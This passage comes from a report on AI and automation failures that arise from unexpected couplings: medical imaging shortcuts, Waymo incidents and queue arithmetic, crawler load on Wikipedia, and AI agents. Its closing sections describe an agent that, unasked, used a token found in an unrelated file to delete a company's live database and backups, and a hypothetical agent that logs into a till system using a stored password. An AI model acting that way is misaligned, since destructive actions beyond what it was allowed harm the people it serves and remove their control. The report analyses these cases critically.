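A sensor's surroundings can also leave clues in the data that improve a model's test results. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks to find signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays. They had 158,323 images from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. A network trained on images from both the NIH and Mount Sinai reached an AUC (the ranking measure from the sepsis study) of 0.931 on new images from those two places, but 0.815 on the Indiana images.

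About 34% of the training images from Mount Sinai showed signs of pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from the NIH. Anyone who knew which hospital an image came from could therefore make a good guess at the diagnosis without looking at the lungs. Zech and colleagues calculated that sorting the images by hospital alone would score 0.861.

That figure follows from where the images came from. Mount Sinai supplied about 92% of the images with pneumonia, and the NIH supplied about 80% of those without. In about 73% of random pairs with one image of each kind, the pneumonia image is from Mount Sinai and the other is from the NIH, so a rule that always ranks Mount Sinai higher gets the order right. In about 25% of pairs, both images are from the same hospital, and the rule is right half the time by chance. Adding 0.73 to half of 0.25 gives roughly 0.86.

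A network could exploit this only if it could tell the hospitals apart. The researchers trained one to do this, and it correctly identified more than 99.9% of the images from each hospital. Many parts of the image helped, especially the corners. In some images, the network had picked out a small metal marker that radiology technicians place beside the patient when they take the X-ray, so the technicians' habits had become an input to a pneumonia test.

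To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was the cause, the researchers selected sets of images in which only those rates varied. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network did about as well in Indiana as on new images from the training hospitals. When one hospital had ten times the other's rate, the network scored higher at the training hospitals but not in Indiana. This comparison is stronger evidence than the drop from 0.931 to 0.815, which could have had other causes. The size of that drop is also uncertain, because the Indiana collection contained only about 40 images with signs of pneumonia.

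Zech and colleagues ran a simulated screening task, so no patient received a wrong diagnosis. Their networks performed significantly worse at an outside hospital than at the training hospital in only three of five comparisons. Still, a hospital that used such a model could change its results by buying a new X-ray machine or different markers, and the person who ordered them would have no reason to tell anyone about the purchase.

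*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* describes the same problem in models built to detect COVID-19, which lost half of their predictive performance on images from new hospital systems. The researchers were looking for misleading clues and reasonably expected fewer of them in a second collection, which came from a single region, but models trained on it failed in the same way.

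Testing on more images from the same hospitals doesn't expose the weakness, because those images contain the same markers. *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers* (2024) notes that developers often test only this way and so miss the problem. A test at an outside hospital can show that something is wrong, though it may not identify which clue the model is using.

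### Robotaxis that honked at one another

A sensor's surroundings also include other machines, some of which react to what the machine carrying the sensor does. In the summer of 2024, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, was renting a parking lot in San Francisco where its driverless cars waited and recharged between rides. The cars began honking at each other in the middle of the night (ABC7 Chicago, *San Francisco residents complain of late-night honking from Waymo driverless cars*, 2024).

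Heise's *Honking in parking lots at night* explains that a safety feature made Waymo cars sound their horns when another vehicle reversed towards them, which set off chain reactions in a crowded parking lot. On a street, the reversing vehicle usually has a human driver, who hears the horn and stops, but in the lot it was another Waymo backing into or out of a space, with more Waymos all around it. The company said it had not expected the feature to go off so often in its own parking lots.

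The honking began on 28 July, and residents were still complaining after Waymo had updated the software at least twice, according to NewsNation's *Driverless Waymo cars still honking despite software fix*.

The harm was only lost sleep, but the case is unusually clear because no part broke and the cars correctly detected other vehicles reversing towards them. An engineer who tested the feature on one car in city traffic would have found that it worked, since the fault occurred only when many cars with the same rule shared a small space. The fault resembles the hidden feedback loops that Sculley and colleagues described, except that these systems all belonged to one company and ran the same software.

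### Stating the conditions in advance

Developers of automated vehicles try to control such surprises by defining an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the system is meant to work. It might cover road types, weather, light, speed and mobile connection. Outside those conditions, the vehicle should not operate or should stop safely. An equivalent for the Thai eye system might have required a darkened room and a minimum connection speed. Google would then have had warning of the conditions in the clinics, though it might also have excluded some of the places that most needed the help.

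An operational design domain is useful only if the system or its operators can tell when conditions fall outside it. A rule against driving in heavy rain needs a rain sensor, a forecast or a person watching, and each adds a new connection that can fail or deliver its warning late.

ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, sets out how to analyse hazards that can arise when nothing has broken, such as when the sun dazzles a working camera. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality", defined as the absence of unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies" (International Organization for Standardization, 2022). These include gaps in the specification as well as poor performance by the vehicle's electronics.

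Mobility Engineering Tech's *Designing and Assessing Vehicle Safety Functions with a Use Case Approach* describes how engineers who follow the standard classify driving scenarios by whether anyone has identified them for analysis and whether they can lead to a hazardous outcome. For example, a dry, empty street is known and safe, while a flooded street is known and unsafe. The full parking lot was an unknown scenario for Waymo's reversing feature until July 2024, and the outcome was bad, at least for the neighbours. There must also be many unknown scenarios that are safe, which people don't notice because nothing goes wrong.

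The known and unsafe scenarios are the easier ones to work on. Engineers can apply measures from the standard, such as changing the system, restricting where it operates or handing control to somebody else. But they can identify a scenario and still fail to handle it. Waymo knew about road works, yet in April 2026 its cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix, and on 18 May seven of them entered lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Waymo restricted freeway driving, changed its software and resumed freeway trips on 25 June.

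Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reported eleven more incidents with closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury. California barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company then stopped freeway trips nationwide. By the end of November it had recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles twice, once over closed lanes and once because cars failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. Both failures involved familiar conditions, so they are poor evidence of failure through connections nobody modelled.

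Waymo's school-bus recall also fails that test, for a different reason. Its cars already had features to avoid blocking priority vehicles such as buses. Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that a software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The software then treated some cars that had stopped for a school bus as being in the way, and they drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing. Police issued 12 citations, and there were no collisions. School buses were on Waymo's list of conditions, but the failure came from an unexpected connection between two parts of its own software. That makes the case more like the upstream changes at Anthropic than like the honking.

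Unknown scenarios need another approach, and ISO covers them in a separate chapter on evaluating the risk that remains. Engineers cannot test a scenario they have not thought of, but they can operate the system widely and count the hazardous surprises. Suppose a fleet makes a million trips without one. If each trip has the same, independent chance p of a hazardous surprise, the chance of seeing none in a million trips is (1 − p)^1,000,000. That falls below 5% once p exceeds about three in a million, so three in a million is a reasonable upper limit on p.

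Predicting a car's behaviour from past trips depends on the weak assumption that future trips will be similar. A million trips through city streets would have given almost no evidence of how Waymos behave in a parking lot full of other Waymos, and a million dry trips in Phoenix give little evidence of how they would handle a storm in Georgia.

### A flood that came before the warning

Waymo's experience with flooding in 2026 shows that a hazard analysis can list a condition but miss how it arises. On 20 April, an unoccupied Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* (2026) reports that floodwater swept a Waymo into a creek in San Antonio. Waymo recalled 3,791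 vehicles.

The car recognised the hazard but responded badly, so the recall report does not show that Waymo had overlooked floods. As a temporary remedy, on the day of the accident, Waymo narrowed what it called the "approved scope of operation" to exclude more of the conditions in which a faster road was likely to flood, by changing the cars' maps and controls based on the weather. This added an entry to the operational design domain, and Waymo relied on outside information to determine when the entry applied.

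One month later, on 20 May, a storm hit Atlanta. An unoccupied Waymo got stuck on a flooded road before the National Weather Service had issued any flash flood warning, watch or advisory. Waymo's own triggers for restricting service had not taken effect either, according to Fox 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car* (2026). The company told the local newspaper that the alerts were only one input to its weather monitoring.

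Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for that newspaper, was in another Waymo that evening. Her usual 20-minute commute took two and a half hours, according to AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026). The car first got stuck when it tried to pull over for safety into a flooded church parking lot. It later drove into a flooded road at normal speed, then chose the deeper of two lanes under a bridge while other cars were getting through in the shallower one. Waymo said only one vehicle in the city needed recovery, but it suspended service in Atlanta and three Texas cities, with San Antonio already closed.

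By then, Waymo's plans included the connection between the weather and the fleet, but the storm exposed an assumption that a warning or some other trigger would come before the water did. This is the same type of mistake as the one with the bag of rolls. Adding "flooded roads" to a list of excluded conditions would not have prompted anyone to question the timing. To find the mistake, someone would have had to ask how the fleet would learn of a flood and how late that information could be.

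A burst water main can also flood a road, even on a clear day with no weather alert. Restrictions based on forecasts don't help then, so the car itself has to stop for deep water. Waymo was still working on software for this when it suspended the service. The company did not answer when AJC asked how a car would respond to water from a burst main.

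## What happens when services around the AI fail or are overloaded?

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo had designed its robotaxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days later. But many of the cars stopped at junctions with their hazard lights flashing, and Waymo suspended its service that evening. The cars relied on a team of people to answer their requests for help, and far more requests were arriving than the team could handle.

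### How the backlog formed

In ambiguous situations, the software in a Waymo car can send a question to a remote assistance agent, who gives advice but does not drive the car. At some traffic lights that had lost power, the software requested confirmation from an agent that it was safe to cross, and the car waited for the answer. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its service, and they had worked in smaller outages. During the blackout, so many requests came close together that the agents fell behind, and the waiting cars added to the traffic jams.

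Waymo (2026) gave a fuller timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses robotaxi companies to carry passengers. Some traffic signals were dark by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 3 p.m., Waymo began calling cars back to its depot because some of its own buildings had also lost power. Requests for confirmation rose far above normal at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. Waymo did not explain in the filing why the surge came five hours after the first signals failed. The sun set shortly before five, which may be a coincidence.

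Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They logged 1,593 "stoppage events", which the CPUC defines as stops of two minutes or more in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these ended when the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the cars in the other cases. Waymo pointed out that the count includes stops with other causes, such as heavy traffic. Even if every stop had happened at a dark signal, the total would be less than a quarter of the 7,000 crossings.

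The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA, 2026) wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled. That figure appears to count stops rather than cars, since Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that Waymo had only about 1,000 robotaxis in San Francisco.

In the first days, experts quoted by Axios suspected that the blackout had cut the mobile connection between the cars and the agents. This was reasonable, because some mobile networks had gone down. Waymo later said that its agents could reach the cars but could not keep up with them. Waymo is an interested party, but it had logs that the experts lacked.

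Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving car safety, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the episode an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not deal with so many cars needing help at once. He thought the company should have suspended service as soon as its cars started having trouble, which by Waymo's timeline was about an hour before it did. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, told Axios that a blackout was not an edge case, since "California loses power all the time."

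Waymo had planned for traffic signals losing power and had designed the link between the cars and the agents. But it misjudged how many requests that link would have to carry when a large blackout affected a large fleet.

### The arithmetic of the queue

Waymo has not published how many confirmation requests its agents received or how quickly they answered them, but invented numbers can show how such a backlog grows. Suppose 800 cars are driving in a blackout and each reaches a dark signal every five minutes, for a total of 160 signals a minute. If the software requests confirmation at 20% of them, the agents receive 32 requests a minute. If they can answer 10 a minute, the backlog grows by 22 requests a minute.

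The queue then grows by 22 requests a minute. After 15 minutes the cars have sent 480 requests and the agents have answered 150, so 330 cars are waiting. At 10 answers a minute, the last car in the queue will wait about 33 minutes.

This is an upper bound, because a stalled car does not reach any more signals and so stops sending requests. To allow for this, let W be the number of cars waiting. The other 800 − W cars each send 0.04 requests a minute (one signal every five minutes, with a request at one signal in five). The queue therefore grows each minute by

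0.04 × (800 − W) − 10 = 22 − 0.04W.

If the queue starts empty, this gives W = 550 × (1 − e^(−0.04t)) after t minutes. About 250 cars are waiting after 15 minutes, and the newest of them will wait about 25 minutes. If nobody intervenes, the queue levels off at 550 cars. The 250 cars still moving then send 10 requests a minute, which is as many as the agents can answer, and each new request waits 55 minutes.

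The real cars met dark signals much less often than the cars in this example. Waymo's 7,000 crossings average between eight and nine per car for the whole day. The example therefore can't be used to estimate how long the actual queue was, but it shows that a backlog can form even if the software handles four signals in five without help and the agents never make a mistake.

In the same invented fleet, the staffing could have looked generous beforehand. Suppose that on an ordinary day each of the 800 cars sends a request once every four hours on average, or 3.3 requests a minute across the fleet. The requests have unrelated causes, such as a double-parked lorry for one car and a film crew for another, so the number arriving each minute follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of independent events. More than ten requests would arrive in only about one minute a day, and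 the agents would soon catch up.

When requests are independent, a larger fleet also needs fewer agents per car. With 8,000 cars, the average rises to 33 requests a minute, but peaks from some cars are partly offset by lulls in others. Enough agents to answer 53 requests a minute would be overrun no more often than before. The company would need a little over five times the staff for ten times the cars, and a manager looking at years of ordinary days would see no reason to hire more.

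A blackout is a common cause, meaning one event that disturbs many units or safeguards at once, so their failures are not independent. The Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025, which disrupted many unrelated companies, was another. When every car meets dark traffic signals in the same hour, the peaks in requests no longer cancel out. The fleet of 800 sends about three times as many requests as its agents can answer. The fleet of 8,000 sends 320 a minute, about six times what its agents can answer. Growth has therefore made the service more fragile in a blackout, even though it has also made it more efficient on normal days.

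This fits Waymo's statement that it introduced the checks during its early deployment and was now changing them to match its current scale. It also gives some support to Koopman and Cummings, who argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* that companies should have to meet extra permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size.

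Only rough figures are public for Waymo's actual staffing. *Advice, not control* (Waymo, 2026) states that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000, or one agent for about 43 cars. Two weeks later, at a San Francisco Board of Supervisors hearing, the company declined to give the ratio of remote operators to cars. The ratio and the worldwide total would not be enough to show whether the staffing was adequate, because that also depends on how long each answer takes and how many agents can switch to one city in an emergency.

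### Cars that blocked other cars

The arithmetic doesn't account for waiting cars getting in the way. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, noted that some robotaxis in pictures of the blackout were blocking others. He wrote most of the piece before Waymo had explained the backlog. One of his guesses was that Waymo had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests when there were too many, which could cause longer delays than the shortage of agents alone.

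Suppose five Waymos are lined up at a junction, and the one at the front was the last to request advice. If agents answer requests in order of arrival, they will advise the four blocked cars before the one that can move. Someone has to know that the five requests come from the same jam and answer the front car first. Smith wrote that this may be difficult for a company whose software and agents treat each car as independent. Waymo has not said how it ordered its queue, so answering in order of arrival is a plausible but unconfirmed explanation for part of the delay.

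Stalled cars slowed the traffic around them, which may also have created more requests. Waymo lists congestion and erratic driving by others among the reasons its cars stopped that day. The midnight honking in Waymo's parking lot built up similarly.

### The effect on emergency services

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) includes an account from the city's emergency departments. The city identified 42 separate reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven involved Waymos blocking public transport, and one bus or tram was delayed by 41 minutes.

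An ambulance dispatched at 5:14 p.m. encountered a disabled Waymo and arrived 40 minutes late. Another Waymo blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. Firefighters sent to the substation had to move a Waymo to let more crews through.

The blackout had already increased these departments' workload. Emergency operators received 3,978 calls that day, about 40% more than average, and the fire department's calls rose by 58%. Most of these calls had nothing to do with robotaxis. But dispatchers also made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the phone, most of it on hold. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes.

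The hotline was supposed to help when a car got stuck in front of a fire engine. At the supervisors' hearing, Waymo said the surge in requests from cars had also delayed its answers to first responders, so the hotline slowed down when they needed it most. There had been a warning six months earlier, on 8 June 2025, when the city's dispatchers called the hotline five times, spent 38 minutes on the phone and got no effective response until the mayor texted Waymo.

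Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. Suspending a ride service stops new trips, but cars already on the street still have to park or return to a depot, which in a blackout means crossing more intersections with dark signals. There is also an existing backlog to clear. In the invented example, the agents would need 33 minutes to clear the 330 waiting cars even if no car sent another request. Some of the reports may have concerned cars that had been stuck for some time.

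The city's figures are rough. Its staff keep records to run emergency services and were too busy to log every stalled car, so SFMTA believes the true number of incidents was higher. It also admits it cannot fully separate the harm done by the cars from the harm done by the blackout. Waymo knew of two cases of first responders moving its cars, while the city had records of at least four.

### What Waymo and the regulators changed

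Waymo told the CPUC that it had made two technical changes by the end of January. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now sets off an internal alert, so staff can respond sooner. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the requests they send.

Both changes would help a great deal in the invented queue. If staff noticed the surge after five minutes and stopped it, 110 cars would be waiting instead of 330. If the software requested confirmation at 5% of dark signals instead of 20%, the agents would receive eight requests a minute and no lasting backlog would form. Without that change, Waymo would have to more than triple the number of agents to keep up. But asking for fewer confirmations means the software would make more decisions about dark junctions with no human check, which is safe only if most of the earlier checks were unnecessary.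 Waymo's record of crossings suggests that they were, but the company has not published how often an agent told a car to wait.

Waymo also told the supervisors that it had trained more hotline staff and created a system for dealing with the most urgent problems first.

These measures had a partial test on 4 July 2026, when more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco for the holiday fireworks. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reported that dozens of Waymos got stuck in traffic afterwards, and some ran out of power and needed a tow. The crowd was also a common cause, but alerts about dark traffic signals don't help a car whose battery runs down in a traffic jam.

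Mayor Daniel Lurie told the state's transportation secretary in a letter that the manual overrides that let emergency workers move the cars reportedly "did not work as designed", according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). The city's own transit agency also apologised for failures of its service that night.

State regulators have dealt more with the blackout's consequences than with its cause. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo declined to say at a CPUC conference on 9 January how many cars had stalled or for how long. The company released the number of stops three weeks later but not their lengths or locations, which the city says it needs for planning.

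In May, CPUC staff asked Waymo how it protects riders during major disruptions. CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) records that the staff found the answer "responsive" and approved Waymo's service expansion on 14 August. San Diego's transit operator had objected, citing the San Francisco blackout, but the staff ruled that the objection was outside the scope of their review and that road safety was a matter for the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The disposition contains no finding on why the backlog formed. A later proposal, Baker's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), covers administrative matters such as exemptions, permit reinstatement and airports.

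In April, the California DMV adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles, described in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. When local officials close an area in an emergency, companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes. The rules also set standards for remote staff and require reports on immobilised vehicles. Some of the rules take effect later than others.

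A 30-second limit is easy to check and would have made a 53-minute call a clear violation. But meeting it on an ordinary day proves little, because the dispatchers' problem arose only when everyone needed help at once. San Francisco had asked for emergency plans that grow with the size of the fleet and joint exercises to test them, which would address that problem more directly. An exercise could simulate a thousand requests in ten minutes and measure how long the last one waits.

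Senator Edward Markey asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate remote assistance across the autonomous vehicle industry (Axios, *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, 2026). In July, Congressman Kevin Mullin proposed national standards to keep robotaxis from blocking first responders (Pho, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*, 2026).

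### Stoppages in Wuhan and at Cruise

On the evening of 31 March 2026, many of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan, China. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Early the next morning, police said the suspected cause was a system failure and reported no injuries.

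The usual figure of at least 100 cars comes from a different source, a traffic officer speaking in a video published by a Shanghai news outlet, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). The headline omits "suspected", although the article reports that the cause was still under investigation.

Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, interviewed a passenger whose car stopped on an elevated ring road. He could not reach customer service. After about half an hour, an automated message in the car cited a "network issue". The 20-minute journey took nearly two hours. The doors opened, but he stayed inside because of the traffic. Online videos showed other vehicles rear-ending some stopped cars.

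Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that so many cars stopping together suggested they had lost communication with Baidu's central system, more than that the driving software was at fault. This is sensible and fits the "network issue" message in the car. But that message may be a stock phrase, and a faulty software update or a bad map sent to every car could also stop them together. The experts who suspected a lost connection in San Francisco also had good reasons.

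Neither the police nor Baidu gave a specific cause in the days after the stoppage. *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026), published five weeks later, gives none either, though it cites Bloomberg's report that China had suspended new permits for driverless cars nationwide. The stoppage shows that the cars in a fleet can fail together, but without a disclosed cause it is not an established case of unmodelled coupling.

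In a smaller stoppage on 11 August 2023, about ten Cruise robotaxis stopped in San Francisco's North Beach neighbourhood and blocked traffic. The CPUC had allowed Cruise and Waymo to expand their paid services in the city the day before. Cruise, which General Motors owned, did explain this stoppage, saying that a large event had strained the mobile network and delayed the company's communication with the cars. The Outside Lands music festival was taking place that weekend in Golden Gate Park, on the other side of the city.

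If Cruise was right, people using their phones at a concert helped stop cars several miles away. The festival's organisers had no reason to think about robotaxis, and an engineer looking at the streets of North Beach would have seen nothing unusual. The only evidence is a short public statement by Cruise. The company published no measurements of the network, and blaming the network would have been less embarrassing than blaming its own software. Cruise closed its robotaxi business after a separate accident later that year, in which one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

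The three stoppages may have had different causes, but in each, cars stood still in traffic. When one car can't determine how to proceed, stopping is often safest, because a stationary car can't run anybody over. But a hundred cars stopped in traffic lanes can delay an ambulance, and a passenger stranded on an elevated road is in some danger. Zhu thought the cars in Wuhan should have been able to pull over.

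SAE J3016, the standard that defines levels of driving automation, requires a level 4 car to be able to reach a "minimal risk condition" without human help. Smith also argues that the standard should set a minimum for what counts as one. In his view, a car that merely pauses in a lane where a human driver would not, and waits for advice, may belong at level 3. Such a rule would make companies state what their cars do when nobody answers a request for advice, and they could then work out what happens if the whole fleet does it at once.

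### Crash alerts from ski slopes

AI can also cause a surge that overwhelms somebody else's service. In September 2022, Apple introduced crash detection on the iPhone 14 and its new watches. The feature uses motion and other sensors, and algorithms that Apple trained on data from driving and real crashes. When it detects what seems to be a severe car crash, the device sounds an alarm. If the owner does not respond, it calls the emergency services and plays a recorded message with the location.

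That winter, skiers' phones began calling emergency services automatically. Falling or stopping abruptly on skis can produce movements like those in a crash, and a skier in a helmet and thick clothes may not notice the phone's alarm. *The New York Times* reported in February 2023 that the emergency call centre in Summit County, Colorado, which serves several ski resorts, had received 185 automated crash calls between 13 and 22 January. Dispatchers could not safely ignore them, because someone who does not answer may be unconscious.

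Apple and the call centre would judge the same error rate differently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the feature makes a false call for one skier in a thousand each day. Apple might find that acceptable, and almost no customer would notice it. But 20,000 skiers with suitable phones would produce 20 false calls a day, all to one small county centre. A national average would not show the problem, because most phone owners are not skiing and the false calls are concentrated in a few places.

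Apple released software updates to adjust the feature, including one in February 2023, but did not publish how much they reduced false calls. It could not simply make the feature much less sensitive, because the automatic call is most valuable when the owner cannot make one. In December 2022, the feature had alerted rescuers to a couple whose car had fallen into a canyon near Los Angeles. Because the false calls cluster, a better remedy would be to adjust the feature for the situations where they are common. A phone on a ski slope, for example, could wait longer before calling or require stronger evidence of a crash. This depends on someone at Apple knowing that ski slopes matter, which the call centres learned first.

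### AI crawlers and Wikipedia

Companies that train AI models collect text and images with crawlers, programs that download web pages automatically. In April 2025, engineers at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that the bandwidth used to download images, videos and other media had grown by 50% since January 2024. They attributed the growth largely to crawlers collecting openly licensed material for AI models.

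Bots accounted for about 35% of Wikimedia's page views but 65% of its most expensive traffic, according to the foundation. People tend to read the same pages at the same time, so Wikimedia stores copies of popular pages in data centres around the world. A reader's request therefore usually travels a short distance and takes little work. Crawlers request everything, including pages that hardly anyone reads, and those requests often have to go to the main data centres, which cost more to serve them.

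The extra load also uses up capacity that Wikimedia keeps for sudden surges. When former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, his English Wikipedia page had more than 2.8 million views in a day, which the system could handle. But many people also played a 1.5-hour video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan. Network traffic doubled, and some of Wikimedia's connections were full for about an hour, so pages loaded slowly for some readers. The engineers fixed this by rerouting traffic, then found that crawlers had already raised the normal level of traffic on those connections, leaving less room for a surge from human readers.

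The foundation set a target of cutting traffic from such crawlers by 20% in requests and 30% in bandwidth over the year from July 2025. It can limit how fast a crawler downloads pages, block the worst offenders, and steer companies towards bulk copies of the data and a paid service built for heavy use. Bulk copies are probably the best option for both sides, since a company can get the same text without requesting millions of pages one by one. Limits work less well against crawlers disguised as ordinary browsers, because engineers must tell them apart from readers and may block some readers by mistake.

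## What new couplings do AI agents create?

People built the connections that failed at Cloudflare and Waymo. An AI agent makes some of its own connections while it runs. An agent is a model that pursues a task over many steps by choosing and calling tools. A tool is any program the model can call, such as one that searches files, queries a database or sends an email.

### How an agent runs

An agent works in a loop. Software gives the model a task and a list of tools. The model writes a plan and a request to use one of the tools. The software runs that tool and adds the result to the text the model reads next, and the model plans again. This continues until the model stops requesting tools. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) describes teams of such agents, in which a message from one agent can restart another's loop.

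Suppose the grocery chain asks an agent to find out why one shop keeps running out of rolls. The agent queries the sales records, which show that roll sales fell overnight to a sixth of their previous level. It searches the company's files about the tills and finds a note saying they now count a bag of six as one unit. The same folder contains a password for the till system, so the agent logs in and changes the setting back. The forecasts recover, but the accounts department had asked for the new unit, and its stock figures are now wrong.

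At the chain, information flowed only from the tills to the forecaster, and an engineer could have listed every file the pipeline opened by reading its code. Nobody can write such a list for the agent in advance, because the files it opens depend on the task and on the contents of the files it has already read. This is a problem for any method that starts from a diagram, including STPA.

### Counting the sequences

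A fixed pipeline with 20 steps in a row has 19 handovers, and engineers can test each one. An agent with 20 tools can call any tool after any other, or the same tool again, which gives 20 × 20 = 400 ordered pairs of calls and 8,000 ordered triples. In general, n tools and k calls give n^k sequences. At one second per test, testing all the triples would take a little over two hours. Testing all of the roughly 10 trillion sequences of ten calls would take more than 300,000 years.

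These numbers overstate the problem because most sequences are harmless and many have the same effect. They can also understate it, since a single tool may let the agent run any command on a computer. Removing tools helps, and going from 20 tools to 10 cuts the number of triples from 8,000 to 1,000.

Even so, an agent can do a lot of damage with just two tools it needs for everyday work. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted a company's live database by searching files and running commands.

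### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS, a company founded by Jer Crane, makes software that car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Crane's post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, gives the most detailed account of the deletion. The company was using an AI agent in Cursor, a programming tool, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment where developers test changes before customers see them.

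The agent ran into login details that did not match and set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It searched for a token, a string of characters that a program presents in place of a password, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. It then sent Railway a single request, which deleted the volume, the live database on it and the volume's backups. The deletion took nine seconds, according to Crane.

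The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental businesses that were Crane's customers had no record of who they were. The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. He spent the day helping the businesses rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

The deletion happened on Friday 24 April, the date on the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page. Crane's post, which Tom's Hardware (2026) reproduced with the date 25 April, describes the deletion as having happened "yesterday afternoon". Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives the date as "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday.

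### Three connections and two accounts of them

The agent's request could do so much damage because of three properties of Railway's service that Crane did not know about or had not allowed for. Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives the same sequence of events as Crane's but differs on some of these properties.

**Token scope.** Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. He wrote that he would never have stored it if he had known it could also delete storage. He complained that Railway's customers could not limit a token to particular operations, environments or resources. Abdelwahab replied that Railway did have tokens limited to a single workspace, project or environment, but that this one had access to the whole account. He conceded that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious.

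Both may be partly right. Abdelwahab lists narrower tokens, but they are limited by where they work, and he mentions none that can only manage domains. So a token created to manage the live site's domains might still have been able to delete that site's database.

**Shared storage.** Railway kept a volume's backups on the volume itself, and Crane found a line in its documentation warning that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". These backups help if somebody corrupts the data, but not if somebody deletes the volume. Abdelwahab said that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer, but that the deletion made backups look unavailable on the customer's screen. Crane believed for two days that he had lost more data than he actually had.

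A customer who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it. The same deletion through the API, the interface that programs use, had no confirmation step and took effect at once. Another customer had lost a volume this way on 13 April. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee explained that the 48-hour window applied only to the website and quoted the API documentation's warning that deletion is permanent.

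PocketOS's picture of its own system left out all three properties, although Railway knew about them. Railway made its own mistake about who would use the API, of the same kind as the bag of rolls. Abdelwahab wrote that scripts and automated pipelines had relied on the API to carry out authenticated requests immediately. The author of a script decides in advance when it should delete something. An agent can send an identical request that no person has planned, and the API treated both the same way.

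On Monday 27 April, Crane posted that Railway had recovered the data (Tom's Hardware, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, 2026). Abdelwahab wrote that the customer had all of it back, but did not say which copy Railway had used. The lasting loss was therefore far smaller than Crane's earlier post suggests, though his customers still spent a weekend without their records. Railway has since extended the 48-hour window to the API and the backups.

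### Hidden connections or poor judgement?

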